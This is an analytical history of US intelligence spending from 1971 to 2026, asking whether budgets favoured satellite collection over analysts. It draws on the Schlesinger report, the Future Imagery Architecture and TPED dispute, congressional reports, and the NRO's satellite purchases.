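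The other replies in *The Intelligence Community and the White House* were just as predictable. The State Department, which had little to lose, was enthusiastic. The Defense Department, which had most of the money, would accept nothing stronger than the weak coordinator. The more interesting challenge came from the Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board, a well-informed group that had been scathing about Sihanoukville. Its chairman told Nixon in June 1971 that the board saw substantial progress despite the agencies' mistakes, casting doubt on the second "disturbing phenomenon", and that it could not substantiate the savings projected in the study.

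Schlesinger still held this view in September 1971, when he was running the Atomic Energy Commission. He privately told a CIA official that far too much money went to collection, particularly tactical and signals intelligence, and not enough to analysis. He considered the CIA's analysts the only truly professional ones in Washington, which makes their weak career prospects seem even more wasteful. As an easier way to reduce the intelligence budget, he also suggested moving some items, such as mapping, into another budget, which would have lowered the total without changing what anyone did.

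### What Nixon ordered in November 1971

In March, Kissinger and Shultz had recommended a version of the second option, together with a powerful director for all Defense Department intelligence. Nixon had initialed his approval, but little happened afterward. Haig expected an exceptional bureaucratic fight, and Kissinger wrote on Haig's memorandum that he preferred to "sit on it".

By the end of July, Smith and his colleague Andrew Marshall were drafting a smaller package that needed no legislation. They warned Kissinger that it would do little by itself to improve the intelligence product, because it would not ensure the extra resources analysis needed. A week earlier, Nixon had talked of cutting intelligence by 25 percent across the board, which would presumably have included analysis.

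*Organization and Management of the U.S. Foreign Intelligence Community* (1971) was the final order, a memorandum that Nixon sent to his senior officials on November 5. He told the Director of Central Intelligence to lead all the agencies, delegate the daily running of the CIA to a deputy and submit a consolidated intelligence budget each year. He also placed most signals intelligence under a single command at the NSA and merged the armed services' mapping organizations. He left the CIA intact and kept the NRO's existing management.

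Several changes did address the argument about incentives. A new committee under Kissinger would tell the agencies what users needed and evaluate what the agencies produced, and a net assessment group would also review the agencies' work. Another new committee would advise the Director on dividing the money. The Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board had wanted the heads of the NSA and the NRO to sit on it, but Haig objected that this would add "special pleaders". The members came from the Defense and State Departments, OMB and the CIA instead. The old Intelligence Board survived in an advisory role, and most of its members still represented agencies that collected or produced intelligence.

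Nixon accepted the report's diagnosis of the balance of spending. He wrote that by far the largest part of the budget went to collection and that savings should come from there. He also thought that "resources devoted to analysis and production should increase" and that analysts should be able to reach high salaries while remaining analysts.

The memorandum was firmer about cutting spending than about strengthening analysis, though. Nixon ordered OMB, the Director and the Secretary of Defense to submit specific reductions for the fiscal 1973 budget. He named no sum for analysis, set no deadline for the increase and asked only that better careers "should be considered". An agency could comply by cutting collection and returning the money to the Treasury, which would raise analysis's share of the budget without adding any analysts.

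Historians and officials have since judged the reforms important. The abstract of *Reading the Riot Act*, a later article on the report, calls it a watershed, with consequential reforms and findings that anticipated those of later inquiries. The CIA's 2008 retrospective, *A Look Back … The Landmark Schlesinger Report, 1971*, says the report led to the creation of an Assistant Secretary of Defense for Intelligence, a Central Security Service under the NSA, the Defense Mapping Agency and a staff to help the Director manage the other agencies. Every later Director also had to oversee the preparation of the agencies' budgets, so at least one official's job included comparing them.

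These changes mostly affected who managed the money, and some of them combined collection organizations. The Director's new staff at first had only CIA employees, which limited its access to the other agencies and contributed to disappointing results. Schlesinger became Director of Central Intelligence in February 1973 with a mandate to make the reforms work, but by July he had left to become Secretary of Defense, whose department held most of the collection money.

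## Future Imagery Architecture: satellites ordered before there was a plan to use the pictures

Schlesinger's complaint about collection came up again after the Cold War, over one very large purchase. In the late 1990s the NRO set out to replace the country's imaging satellites through the Future Imagery Architecture (FIA), and Congress soon concluded that nobody had planned how to pay for using the pictures. Committees and commissions examined the program in public, so it is better documented than the cases Schlesinger described. They largely agreed that the satellites had come first, but the effort to use the pictures lacked more than money.

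### The House study of 1996

*IC21*, a 1996 staff study by the House Permanent Select Committee on Intelligence, examined how the intelligence agencies should adapt to the end of the Cold War. Its chapter on collection reports that collection's share of the intelligence budget was growing. The overall budget had been shrinking, but collection had been cut less than other activities since 1992, and the NRO's budget was still growing. The staff used the term "downstream" for processing, exploitation, analysis and dissemination.

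The 1991 Gulf War had exposed the weakness of dissemination in particular. According to the Congressional Research Service's April 2002 report *Imagery Intelligence*, people had to carry some satellite pictures to military commanders by hand. Critics cited in *IC21* also complained that the ground systems for new satellites tended to arrive late, so equipment worth billions of dollars ran below its potential for long periods.

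The committee believed that an extra dollar would do more good downstream of collection than on collection itself. If true, that would establish a bias toward collection, but the staff did not measure the return on either kind of spending. They also reported that an official group, the Intelligence Capabilities Task Force, had disagreed, finding collection and analysis fairly well balanced, with perhaps a slight case for more collection. Some people pointed out that disputes over an assessment usually end only when new data arrive. Satellites also have spare capacity for crises, so running them below their limit in quiet times is not necessarily wasteful.

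The committee's chairman thought smaller satellites using commercial technology could make the argument about balance unnecessary, because they would cost far less and free money for other things. The NRO instead planned to cut the number of satellites by nearly half and put more equipment on each, which roughly doubled the cost per satellite.

### What the new satellites were to deliver

FIA was closer to what the chairman wanted. The Lexington Institute's *Spy Satellites* describes it as a program to replace a few large satellites with smaller, more numerous ones that were cheaper to launch and passed over important targets more often. The NIMA Commission, which Congress set up in 1999 to review the agency that interpreted the pictures, expected the volume of imagery to rise more than tenfold. FIA was also the first NRO system whose designers worked mainly from users' stated requirements,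 with a cap on total cost.

Planners expected aircraft and commercial satellites, rather than FIA, to provide most of the area coverage that users required in peacetime. Yet the government had budgeted almost nothing for commercial imagery and was proposing to invest less in reconnaissance aircraft. If the budget was biased, it therefore favored large government satellites over cheaper sensors as well as over analysts. Similarly, *IC21* had reported in 1996 that inexpensive collection projects had more trouble getting money than costly ones.

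### Why more pictures raised the cost of every step

The pictures would go to NIMA, which the government had formed in October 1996 by merging photo interpreters with mapmakers. NIMA also had to buy most of the systems for TPED (tasking, processing, exploitation and dissemination). According to the NIMA Commission, each of these four parts becomes more expensive as the number of pictures grows.

Tasking depends on trained intermediaries who understand both the request and the equipment. More satellites make pictures less scarce, but someone must still decide which requests go to satellites, which to aircraft under a regional commander's control, and which to a company that charges for each order.

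Processing is automatic, so its need for computers and storage grows directly with the data. Exploitation needs people and workstations, and NIMA was already short of experienced people. Forty percent of its imagery analysts had been in the job for less than two years, and the veterans spent some of their time training them.

Delivering the pictures has historically cost more than deciding who should get them. More and larger pictures need more communications capacity. A different agency managed that capacity, and it was unclear who was responsible for the final link to troops in the field.

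The commission attributed TPED's high price to the way these increases multiply. The table gives an example, using the commission's factors for sharper and larger pictures and for the number of users, and assuming ten times as many pictures.

| Change | Multiplies the data by | Cumulative increase |
|---|---|---|
| Resolution improves from one meter to half a meter | 4 | 4 |
| Each picture covers four times the area | 4 | 16 |
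| Satellites take ten times as many pictures | 10 | 160 |
| Twice as many users receive them (delivery only) | 2 | 320 |

FIA's increase in data may have been smaller, since the expected tenfold rise in imagery could already include larger pictures. Computing was also getting cheaper quickly, but even if its price halved every 18 months, it would take about 11 years to offset a 160-fold increase.

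A tenfold rise in imagery did not justify ten times as many analysts. The commissioners noted that many of the extra pictures would show the same target more often, and that "watching grass grow does not take a lot of exploitation." They still thought NIMA needed considerably more money for TPED as a whole.

### Congress puts conditions on the money

In 1998 Congress authorized FIA but froze its funds until officials identified what TPED would require. According to the Congressional Research Service, Strom Thurmond, who chaired the Senate Armed Services Committee, criticized the hold for complicating the NRO's work. He suspected that some of those worried about FIA's cost wanted to make it less useful to the military and spend the savings on programs for national policymakers.

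The House Permanent Select Committee on Intelligence had approved FIA on condition that the administration take vigorous steps on TPED. By May 1999 it was complaining, in its report on the next year's bill, *Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2000* (1999), that it had seen no serious commitment to pay for solutions, which it expected to cost billions of dollars. Representatives of three senior military commanders had told the committee that they generally supported new collection systems but feared the data would be relatively useless without the people and tools to analyze them. These witnesses are fairly persuasive because they used the pictures and had no obvious reason to play down the value of satellites.

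The committee also expected trouble from the Enhanced Imagery System, an upgrade due much sooner than FIA, which threatened to overwhelm the analysts almost immediately. This is stronger evidence of a bias toward collection than the lack of a plan for FIA, whose satellites were still years away. NIMA would probably need many more analysts than it projected, but the committee did not think hiring alone would solve the problem. It also wanted better software and research into ways of directing analysts to the pictures that mattered.

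The House debated the final version of the bill on November 9, 1999, shortly after the NRO had awarded the satellite contract. In the debate, printed in the Congressional Record (1999), committee chairman Porter Goss compared the combination of collection and processing to "a Ferrari welded to a Ford Falcon." Julian Dixon, the committee's senior Democrat, said the administration should scale back the satellites if it could not budget properly for TPED.

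Jerry Lewis, who chaired the House subcommittee on defense spending, said that FIA would be the most expensive program in the history of American intelligence, that there had been no plan to fund TPED, and that it did no good to "take pictures that no one will ever see." The act for fiscal 2000 therefore warned the administration that Congress would not pay for FIA without a plan to process its data.

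Lewis's remark is a little too strong. The Congressional Research Service notes that it can make technical sense to invest in a collection system before arranging to use its data, and that a large archive may prove valuable in an unexpected war. James Clapper, then director of NIMA, acknowledged in 2002 that the agencies collected far more than they could process, but said this was "not all bad" because they could refer to the material later. But an archive needs storage, an index and people to search it, and these are also TPED costs.

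In August 2000 Congress removed the funding for a different satellite project, Discoverer II, which was meant to test radar satellites. House appropriators feared that a full fleet would cost about $25 billion. They found that the Defense Department had not compared the project with other ways of doing the same work, or studied how its data would affect an already overtaxed processing system. That finding is direct evidence, for this project at least, that officials had not examined the trade-off between collection and processing. The Congressional Research Service saw an unmistakable message in the willingness to cancel the project to free money for TPED.

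### A $1.5 billion plan and a $3 billion estimate

In response, the administration's fiscal 2001 budget request included a first payment on a TPED program that would cost $1.5 billion over several years. A task force of the Defense Science Board, a panel that advises the Pentagon, concluded in April 2000 that the work would cost $3 billion.

Later press accounts put the budget for FIA's satellites at about $5 billion. By that figure, the administration was offering 30 cents for TPED for each dollar budgeted for satellites, and the task force wanted 60 cents. These ratios are rough because the satellite figure may leave out launches and operations, and the TPED money was for modernization, on top of what NIMA already spent.

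The $1.5 billion and $3 billion estimates may also have covered different work. NIMA had no settled definition of TPED, and a version that handled pictures from aircraft and commercial satellites would cost more than one built for FIA alone. The House committee had better evidence of a shortfall than the gap between these estimates. It called the request for 2001 a substantial investment but found it well below the range that the administration itself had told Congress was necessary.

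The Senate committee was harsher. *Imagery modernization gets boost* (Verton, 2000) reports that the committee concluded the proposed funding for the first of three phases, from 2001 to 2005, would pay for only 25 percent of the most important work. The second phase was to add full support for the new satellites by 2007, and the third would bring in aircraft and other kinds of intelligence by 2009. The committee expected each of these later phases to have significant costs of its own, and feared that low initial funding would push a disproportionate share of the total cost into later years.

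### The NIMA Commission and the limits of money

The NIMA Commission began work in early 2000 and reported in January 2001. Its nine members concluded that the intelligence agencies were "collection centric", thinking first about building and operating satellites and only afterward about how to task them and use what they collected.

The government had funded FIA without seriously considering the cost of TPED, and the commissioners saw signs that current plans significantly underestimated that cost. NIMA's first budget had simply combined the projects of the offices that formed it, because nobody had worked out what the new agency's duties would cost. NIMA had also inherited no research program and spent far too little on research, while the NRO had a directorate for advanced technology with a firm claim on 10 percent of the NRO's resources.

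The commissioners also reported that since 1997 NIMA's resources had grown faster than those of any other program in the intelligence community, because both the president and Congress had increased them. This fits their diagnosis less well, since the government was not ignoring the agency. NIMA may still have been short of money, because it started from a low base and its duties were expanding. But the commission got most of its information from NIMA's officers and customers, and both groups stood to gain from a finding that the agency needed more.

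The report criticizes NIMA itself just as strongly. The agency lacked enough engineers and purchasing specialists to acquire a system as complicated as TPED, and had no stable plan to build from. After several briefings from officials, the commissioners still could not tell where TPED ended or which sensors it would serve. They had little confidence that NIMA could complete the purchase successfully.

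They gave the example of a new workstation for imagery analysts. NIMA had hired a contractor to replace an older model, but analysts complained that the new one moved smoothly across an image at only half the old speed. Its hardware cost at least $45,000 and its software about another $100,000. A small team inside NIMA had built a workstation from ordinary commercial parts that was faster than both and met almost all the specifications, with hardware costing no more than $25,000. The cost of its software was unsettled, so the total saving was uncertain. Even so, NIMA had spent money on exploitation and received a workstation that analysts liked less than the one they already had.

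The example weakens the view that funding alone was at fault. How much another dollar achieves depends on who spends it, and a dollar for TPED in 2000 might have bought very little. If so, TPED's low budget would not prove a bias toward collection, however many pictures went unexamined. The satellites would not be justified either, because their pictures would be worth less if NIMA could not use them. The sensible course might have been to slow FIA until NIMA was ready, much as Dixon had proposed.

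The commission rejected the argument that NIMA should get less money because it might waste it. The work had to be done, and the commissioners could not think of a case in which an inadequate organization had done a job more cheaply than a first-rate one. They proposed a special office within NIMA, exempt from the usual limits on pay and staff numbers, to design and buy TPED over about five years. The proposal would have increased both NIMA's funding and the return on it. NIMA may also have lacked engineers because of earlier neglect, in which case its weakness was partly a result of the bias toward collection and does not fully justify it.

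The parallel NRO Commission argued in November 2000 that the country was investing too little in satellite reconnaissance, and that demand for the NRO's data had never been greater. Each commission found that the agency it had studied needed more money. One of them may have been right, or both, if the whole enterprise was too small for what commanders and policymakers expected of it.

### Incentives on the record and incentives inferred

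According to the reports, the NRO had a budget for building satellites but did not have to pay most of the cost of using their pictures, which fell on NIMA. Users received government pictures free, as Schlesinger had complained in 1971. They had to buy commercial pictures from the same budgets that paid for what the NIMA Commission called "beans and boots and bullets". A commander therefore had good reason to ask for more government imagery and little reason to think about its cost.

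The officials who reviewed the budget had weak incentives to object. The Director of Central Intelligence had a staff to compare programs, but *IC21* reports that the staff members were on loan from the agencies and would eventually return, which made it awkward to criticize the agencies' projects. Congress shared the blame because it often examined items of a few million dollars more carefully than large programs.

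Other motives are only inferences. The cap on FIA's cost gave planners a reason to leave TPED out of the program, because doing so would make the satellites look more affordable. They may well have acted on that reason, but the reports describe neglect and do not allege a deliberate omission. The NRO's prestige and its contractors' lobbying plausibly helped the satellites too, but the evidence for that is thinner than the evidence about divided budgets.

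Some of the gap may also have a more innocent cause, which is that the agencies' responsibilities had recently been reorganized. According to the NRO Commission, the NRO had often built entire systems, including the means to task the satellites, process the data and distribute the results. Other agencies later took over much of that work. FIA began only about a year after NIMA opened, when the old arrangement had ended and the new one may not yet have worked. If so, FIA is a poor guide to how the NRO had bought satellites in earlier decades.

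### The cancellation, and what became of TPED

*Death of a spy satellite program* (2007), Physics Today's summary of an investigation by Philip Taubman of The New York Times, dates the start of the satellite program's crisis to about May 2002. Boeing, the contractor, was still sending reassuring reports, but important parts of the design looked increasingly unworkable. A review panel found the project far behind schedule and expected it to exceed its $5 billion budget by $2 billion to $3 billion, but still advised the government to continue. The Lexington Institute quotes a later panel as calling the program "underfunded, technically flawed and not executable."

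The government cancelled the optical satellites in 2005, according to the blog post *Tale of Two Programs* (2007). That date fits a recollection in Arms Control Wonk's *FIA Autopsy* (2007) that the end already seemed near in August 2005. Accounts of the project's size vary, and *Spy Sat Lessons Part One* (Sieff, 2007) puts it at $4 billion. The NRO's difficulties continued with a later imaging program, BASIC, when senior officials withheld the agency's usual authority to approve the program's progress from one stage to the next (*NRO Loses Decision Powers on Hush Hush Program*, 2008).

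The failure also revealed an incentive to be optimistic. Nowinski, a Boeing manager on the project, told the Times that the company had reported problems but that it was "in my best interests to be very optimistic". The remark appears in Glenbrook's *Spectacular Failure*, an article on project management. Other military space programs were optimistic too. In 2006 GAO, the audit office of Congress, examined six of them and found that their original cost estimates had been unrealistic about such things as the maturity of the technology and the schedule.

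Low estimates can tilt a budget toward collection even if nobody intends it. A satellite program is easier to fund ahead of analysts at $5 billion than at $8 billion, and by the time officials learn the true cost, the government has already spent much of the money. But low estimates do not explain why FIA failed. Arms Control Wonk blames requirements that were unrealistic for the money, technology and expertise available, while Sieff points to a shortage of engineers in American industry and to the way Congress and the government do business.

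The cancellation also meant that NIMA never faced the flood of FIA pictures that Congress had feared. If the government had spent $3 billion on TPED by 2005, some of the new capacity might have sat idle for a while, although pictures from other satellites and aircraft would have used part of it.

The government's actual spending is only partly known. In April 2001 Peter Marino, who had chaired the NIMA Commission, told a Senate subcommittee that NIMA's budget was still far too small and called the situation "a recipe for disaster". That September the House committee complained of "totally inadequate planning and investment", but its bill for fiscal 2002 included initial funding for NIMA's modernization. The Senate Armed Services Committee found that NIMA had needed to move millions of dollars out of its modernization budget, mostly to modify old systems. The Congressional Research Service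 expected the extra money for intelligence after the attacks of September 11, 2001, to relieve some of the problems.

No later public total appears to show whether TPED received the $1.5 billion, the $3 billion or some other amount. Some of the money Congress had demanded may be part of the geospatial program's growth between 2004 and 2013.

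## Satellite orders and analyst jobs when budgets fall and rise, 1991 to 2026

If budgets favor collection, the bias should be easiest to see when total spending changes, with cuts falling mostly on people and new money going mostly to hardware. The years since 1991 fit this pattern only in part. Staff numbers kept falling in the late 1990s after budgets had leveled off, and the NRO ordered the satellites of the Future Imagery Architecture while most intelligence agencies were still losing staff. But in the decade after 2001, the NRO's budget grew more slowly than those of the other large agencies. Since 2023, the NRO has launched satellites faster than ever, and the government has set out to reduce the number of people who work in intelligence.

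### How the cuts of the 1990s fell

In 1991 Congress and the George H. W. Bush administration agreed to cut intelligence personnel by 17.5 percent by 1997. According to *The Cost of Intelligence*, a chapter of the Aspin-Brown Commission's 1996 report, this came to less than 3 percent a year, and the agencies achieved it largely by not replacing people who left. The agencies later extended the cuts to 2001, by which time they expected to have lost about 24 percent of their 1991 staff.

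Spending had also fallen, by about 21 percent after inflation since 1989, which suggests that people and equipment had been cut about equally up to then. But according to *The Cost of Intelligence*, planners expected spending to stay roughly level for the rest of the decade while staff fell from 82.5 percent of the 1991 number to 76 percent, a further drop of 8 percent. The agencies would therefore have had about 9 percent more money per employee in 2001 than in 1997. Some of the extra money would have gone to salaries and contractors, and the projections don't show how much would have bought hardware.

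The NRO had the highest funding of any intelligence program in 1996 but virtually no federal workforce, because private contractors did its work. An across-the-board cut in government employees therefore took almost nothing from it. This could happen without anyone preferring satellites to analysts, as long as Congress and the White House measured cuts by the number of government jobs eliminated. Those jobs are easy to count and politically attractive to cut.

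The agencies had also grown a great deal before the cuts began. The Commission compared 1996 with 1980:

| | Change since 1980 |
|---|---|
| Intelligence spending, after inflation | +80% |
| Other defense spending, after inflation | −4% |
| NSA staff | +22% |
| CIA staff | +8% |
| DIA staff | +80% |

The DIA's increase came mainly from taking over other organizations' work and people. At the CIA and the NSA, staff had grown far less than intelligence spending as a whole. This is better evidence of a shift toward equipment than the cuts of the 1990s provide, although the staff figures exclude contractors' employees, some of whom did analysis.

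George Tenet, who ran the CIA from 1997 to 2004, gave the 9/11 Commission a much bleaker account. Zegart (2023), in *I Spy a Problem*, quotes his testimony that the intelligence agencies lost a quarter of their workforce in the 1990s. Tenet called the loss "devastating", above all for all-source analysis and recruiting informants, the two activities that depended most on people. By the middle of the decade, the CIA had almost stopped hiring analysts and the case officers who recruit and handle informants.

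Tenet had an obvious reason to blame earlier budgets, since he was explaining a failure that happened under his leadership. His figures for the CIA also show staff falling by 16 percent and the budget by 18 percent, so the agency doesn't seem to have protected its equipment at the expense of its people. But the same percentage cut can hurt analysis more than collection. A satellite already in orbit keeps taking pictures after a budget cut, while an office of twenty analysts that loses four immediately loses a fifth of its capacity. The agencies made this worse by relying on departures to reduce staff, because they couldn't choose who left. A hiring freeze also has a delayed effect, since an analyst the CIA turned away in 1995 could have had six years of experience by 2001.

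Zegart, a political scientist who studies intelligence agencies, doubts that money was the main problem. She cites two of the September 11 hijackers, Khalid al-Mihdhar and Nawaf al-Hazmi, who attended an al-Qaeda meeting in Malaysia in January 2000. The CIA photographed al-Mihdhar and learned his full name and passport number, and that he had an American visa. By March it also knew that al-Hazmi had arrived in the United States. Some fifty to sixty people at the agency could see this information, yet for about a year and a half nobody put the men on the State Department's watchlist or told the FBI. The CIA had no habit of watchlisting terrorists and no formal training in how to do it.

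More analysts might not have helped in this case, because people had already read the material. But the same work contains evidence that analysis suffered from neglect as well as bad habits. A Justice Department investigation found that the FBI had rated most of its analysts unqualified, and agents earned promotions by securing convictions. An organization can undervalue analysis through its career incentives and customs even when its budget is generous, much as Schlesinger argued in 1971.

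### No rule for how much to spend, and no price

Congress asked the Aspin-Brown Commission whether spending on collection and analysis was "seriously at variance with United States needs." The commissioners looked for a standard for judging this but found none.

They considered tying the budget to the wars the Defense Department planned to fight, then two large regional conflicts at once. But the president and other civilians needed intelligence that had little to do with those wars. Military needs also set no upper limit on spending. A commander who wants to know where every enemy unit is at all times can use another sensor, a faster ground station and a quicker link to the troops. Basing the budget on threats worked no better, since agencies can usually move their collectors from a fading threat to a new one, and new collectors take years to build.

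The commissioners concluded that any precise criterion would be too simplistic. They found that most secretaries of defense had started from the previous year's amount, adjusted it for the direction of the defense budget and for new projects, and treated intelligence somewhat better than other programs. Although this practice does not directly address how money is divided between collection and analysis, it tends to preserve the existing split. In 1996, the House Permanent Select Committee on Intelligence found that the division of money among the different kinds of collection was also largely static, and that the agencies seemed unable or unwilling to trade one against another. The committee also wanted more spacecraft because demand exceeded what the existing ones could supply.

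Charging users was another possible source of discipline. Officials who used intelligence admitted to the Commission that they would ask for less if their own departments had to pay. The commissioners nevertheless rejected the idea for practical reasons:

- Nobody knew how to put a price on an analysis, a map or a photograph.
- Agencies sometimes need to warn a department that has not asked for anything, or that has already spent its yearly allowance.
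- Somebody would have to keep the accounts and decide whether to cut off departments that did not pay.

The objection about warnings is the strongest, because a department can't sensibly decide what a warning is worth before reading it. The pricing problem seems less serious, since an agency could charge what a picture costs to take and process without knowing what it is worth. Commanders would at least have seen from the price that one request used more resources than another. But charging might also have hurt analysis, if users had bought fewer written assessments and kept buying pictures.

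The Commission's staff then reviewed the planned budget for 1996 to 2001, looking for duplication and excess. They sorted the programs into seven areas. Four combined collection with processing, one each for signals, imagery, human sources and technical measurements. The other three were analysis, mixed programs and infrastructure. Within each area, they subdivided the spending by purpose. This arrangement made it easier to find two imagery programs that did the same job than to ask whether some of the imagery money would do more good in analysis.

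The commissioners called the staff's judgments subjective. They thought cuts might be possible without harming national security, but did not say where. They recommended that the Director of Central Intelligence, the Secretary of Defense and OMB conduct a more rigorous review comparing all intelligence spending on a particular target. For North Korean missiles, for example, officials could then have compared another satellite directly with a larger team of Korean-speaking analysts.

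Among the savings the Commission expected from its own recommendations, it put a figure only on personnel costs, which a one-time authority to reshape the workforce might cut by $2 billion to $3 billion over ten years. Sharing space reconnaissance with other countries could also save money "in time," but the chapter gives no amount. Even reviewers with no stake in satellites found it easier to calculate the savings from a smaller staff.

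### The House committee tries to move money to people

Intelligence spending rose again after the attacks of 2001. Zegart estimates that the total grew from about $60 billion in fiscal 2001 to $89.8 billion in 2022, both in 2022 dollars. In November 2004 President George W. Bush ordered the CIA to increase its numbers of analysts and clandestine officers by half. The House Intelligence Committee welcomed the order but wrote in June 2005 that it saw only the beginnings of modest change. The CIA's workforce was over a quarter larger in 2013 than a decade before, but the published totals do not separate analysts from other employees.

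Satellites did not absorb most of the new money between 2004 and 2013. According to SpaceNews, the NRO's 2013 request was only 12 percent above its 2004 budget, while the CIA, the NSA and the geospatial program had each grown by more than 50 percent. The NRO gained about $1.1 billion over those nine years and the CIA $5.3 billion. The troubled Future Imagery Architecture probably inflated the NRO's 2004 budget, which makes its later growth look smaller. Even so, these figures are evidence that satellites do not always gain the most when budgets rise.

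The House Intelligence Committee's report *Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2006* (2005) describes the president's budget request as "weighted far too heavily toward expensive technical systems." The committee complained that the agencies would not cancel even badly flawed programs and spend the savings on people. Its bill therefore moved a significant amount from technical programs to human intelligence and analysis, but the sums are classified. Some of that money would have gone to recruiting informants, which is also collection, so the bill would partly have shifted money from one kind of collection to another.

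In March, a presidential commission on intelligence about weapons of mass destruction had similarly complained that satellite overruns tended to "suck resources from the rest of the intelligence budget," as quoted in SpaceDaily's *US Panel Seeks To Shift Spy Money From Satellite To Agents* (2005). An agency can postpone hiring to cover an overrun more easily than it can abandon a half-built satellite.

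Pete Hoekstra, the committee's chairman, described such a case to Waterman (2005) in *Intel Bill Slashes Big Ticket Satellites*. One program was so late and over budget that it could not continue as it was, but the bill kept it because the country needed what it would provide. Hoekstra expected the overrun to be large and said the agencies would have to ask Congress for more money or take it from other programs. He also said technical collection had no coherent overall plan, so officials decided on each program more or less in isolation.

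Two Democrats on the committee, Jane Harman and Anna Eshoo, worried about the contractors. Harman said in Government Executive's *House intelligence bill cuts technical programs, beefs up human capabilities* (2005) that sudden cuts could leave gaps in intelligence and erode the industrial base, meaning the companies and skilled workers able to build such systems. Eshoo told Waterman that a team of engineers, once dispersed, could not be reassembled. She also said that the office of the new Director of National Intelligence was already reviewing technical collection, and that the bill would prejudge the outcome. Both women had local reasons to raise the concern, since they represented California, a center of the satellite industry, but it is still reasonable because specialized teams are hard to rebuild.

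The House passed the bill on June 21, 2005. The Senate Intelligence Committee approved its own version on September 29, but according to the Congressional Research Service (2005), the full Senate had not taken it up when Congress adjourned on December 22. Neither version became law. The Senate Intelligence Committee's *Report to Accompany S. 372, the Intelligence Authorization Act* (2007) notes that fiscal 2006 was the first year since 1978 for which Congress had enacted no intelligence authorization.

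Congress passed an intelligence authorization bill for fiscal 2008, but President Bush vetoed it, and none became law until October 2010. In the meantime, according to *Intelligence Authorization Legislation* (Grimmett and Lange, 2012), Congress met the legal requirement with a clause in the annual defense spending acts that deemed all the intelligence spending in those acts to be authorized. The clause, about sixty words long, replaced bills and reports that normally ran to hundreds of pages. Influence therefore shifted to the defense appropriators, whose subcommittees each had 15 to 20 staff members for the entire defense budget, while each intelligence committee had about 40 for intelligence alone.

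This weakened the people best placed to compare satellites with analysts, but the failure of one bill cannot fully explain the balance of spending. Even in years when Congress passed authorization acts, it had often approved satellites over objections. Senator Christopher Bond, the vice chairman of the Senate committee, said in 2007 that its leaders had opposed a collection program since 2000 because its data would not be worth the cost. The government ended the program only years later, after losing billions of dollars. The House committee was not consistently skeptical. Grimmett and Lange cite press reports from 2004 that it had supported a classified satellite that the Senate committee had originally opposed, and that the satellite's cost had nearly doubled, from $5 billion to almost $9.5 billion.

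### Buying satellites to keep suppliers in business

By 2014 the House committee had become less willing to pay to protect the industrial base. After an eighteen-month study, which it approved unanimously, the House Intelligence Committee (2014) reported on July 31 that the government was buying intelligence satellites faster than it needed them. It found that the NRO's concerns about keeping the satellite market stable were "not fully justified."

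A spy satellite may contain parts that only one small company knows how to make, and that company may have no other customer for them. If the NRO waits several years between orders, the company may close or lay off its specialists. The next satellite will then cost more and may be less reliable. Steady orders avoid this and also lower the price of each satellite.

The committee objected that officials had compared prices per satellite instead of total costs. SpaceNews describes a hypothetical example from the unclassified summary, based on a real type of satellite. In it, the NRO adds two satellites to an order and saves $140 million through more efficient production, but spends $2.5 billion building and launching two satellites it doesn't need. The net loss is $2.36 billion. At the $200,000 a year assumed earlier for an analyst, that would pay for 1,180 analysts for ten years.

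The House Intelligence Committee accepted that a slower pace could raise the cost of each satellite. According to *Bipartisan House Intelligence Committee Report Concludes NRO Buys Excess Satellites*, it compared this added cost with the price of an excess satellite. In some cases it examined, shutting down a production line and restarting it later was expensive but still much cheaper than buying unneeded satellites. The risk of failure did not change this conclusion, because the NRO's satellites very rarely failed.

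The NRO also relied heavily on its main contractors for information about which suppliers were in danger, and could not see enough of their business to check it. The contractors profit from larger orders, so they have an incentive to pass on a supplier's worries without questioning them. The committee wanted the Director of National Intelligence's office to verify the claims with data that didn't come from contractors. It also wanted the NRO to ask bidders for prices at several rates of production, including one based only on need. Congress would then know how much it was paying to protect the suppliers.

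The NRO rejected the finding on August 6. In a statement to SpaceNews, it said that the Director of National Intelligence and the Secretary of Defense reviewed all its major programs, and that Congress had to authorize and fund them. It said these reviews ensured the best balance of risk and cost, and that its systems were "not bought in advance of need."

The reply describes who approved the purchases but does not address the charge that nobody had checked the contractors' information. It has some force against the committee, which had helped approve the satellites it now called unnecessary. An editorial in SpaceNews drew the same conclusion and suggested that Congress needed to improve its own oversight. The NRO also had recent reasons for caution. According to SpaceNews, at least eleven launches since September 2010 had helped restore capabilities weakened by earlier problems, including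 a cancelled program. An agency that has experienced such a gap may reasonably consider a spare satellite necessary, so the disagreement may partly be about what counts as necessary.

The committee's finding is the best evidence of an industrial incentive because it includes a mechanism and a worked example. But most of the study is classified, so outsiders can't tell how many extra satellites the NRO bought. The fiscal 2014 authorization act included the recommendation on production rates. A House bill around that time also proposed cutting space programs by more than $130 million, according to SpaceNews' *House recommends reduced funding for spy satellites*. The proposed cut was a little over 1 percent of the NRO's 2013 request and far less than the price of one satellite in the committee's example.

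Analysts had no comparable protection. Eshoo's argument about engineers applies to them too, since a team that understands the Iranian nuclear program also takes years to rebuild. Yet when the CIA nearly stopped hiring analysts in the 1990s, it did not keep extra analysts on the payroll to preserve their skills. One likely reason is that spending on intelligence equipment supports companies outside the government, which can tell Congress how a cut would affect them. The Congressional Research Service's *Intelligence, Surveillance, and Reconnaissance (ISR) Programs* notes that most of the money for surveillance and reconnaissance goes to research, development and procurement, while personnel costs are comparatively low.

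### Hundreds of small satellites and a smaller staff

The NRO has since switched from buying a few large satellites to buying many small ones that work together, a design it calls a proliferated architecture. If one satellite fails or an enemy destroys it, the others continue, and they can photograph the same place more often. In October 2023 the agency's deputy director, Major General Christopher Povak, said it planned to quadruple its fleet over the next decade and deliver ten times as many signals and images (Breaking Defense, *NRO plans 10 fold increase in imagery signals intel output*, 2023).

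By March 2026 the NRO had more than 200 satellites in orbit and nearly 3,000 employees, according to its principal deputy director's testimony to Congress, *Statement for the Record of Mr. William Adkins* (Adkins, 2026). A SpaceX rocket launched another group of satellites on December 5, 2026. *SpaceX Launches US Spy Satellites Amid Growing China Space Threat* (Greenwood, 2026) counts this as the sixteenth launch for the new network and the NRO's seventh of the year. The agency doesn't publish an exact number of satellites. The small satellites will not necessarily replace the large ones, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *NRO’s Proliferated Satellite Constellation Outperforming Expectations*, so the government may end up paying for both.

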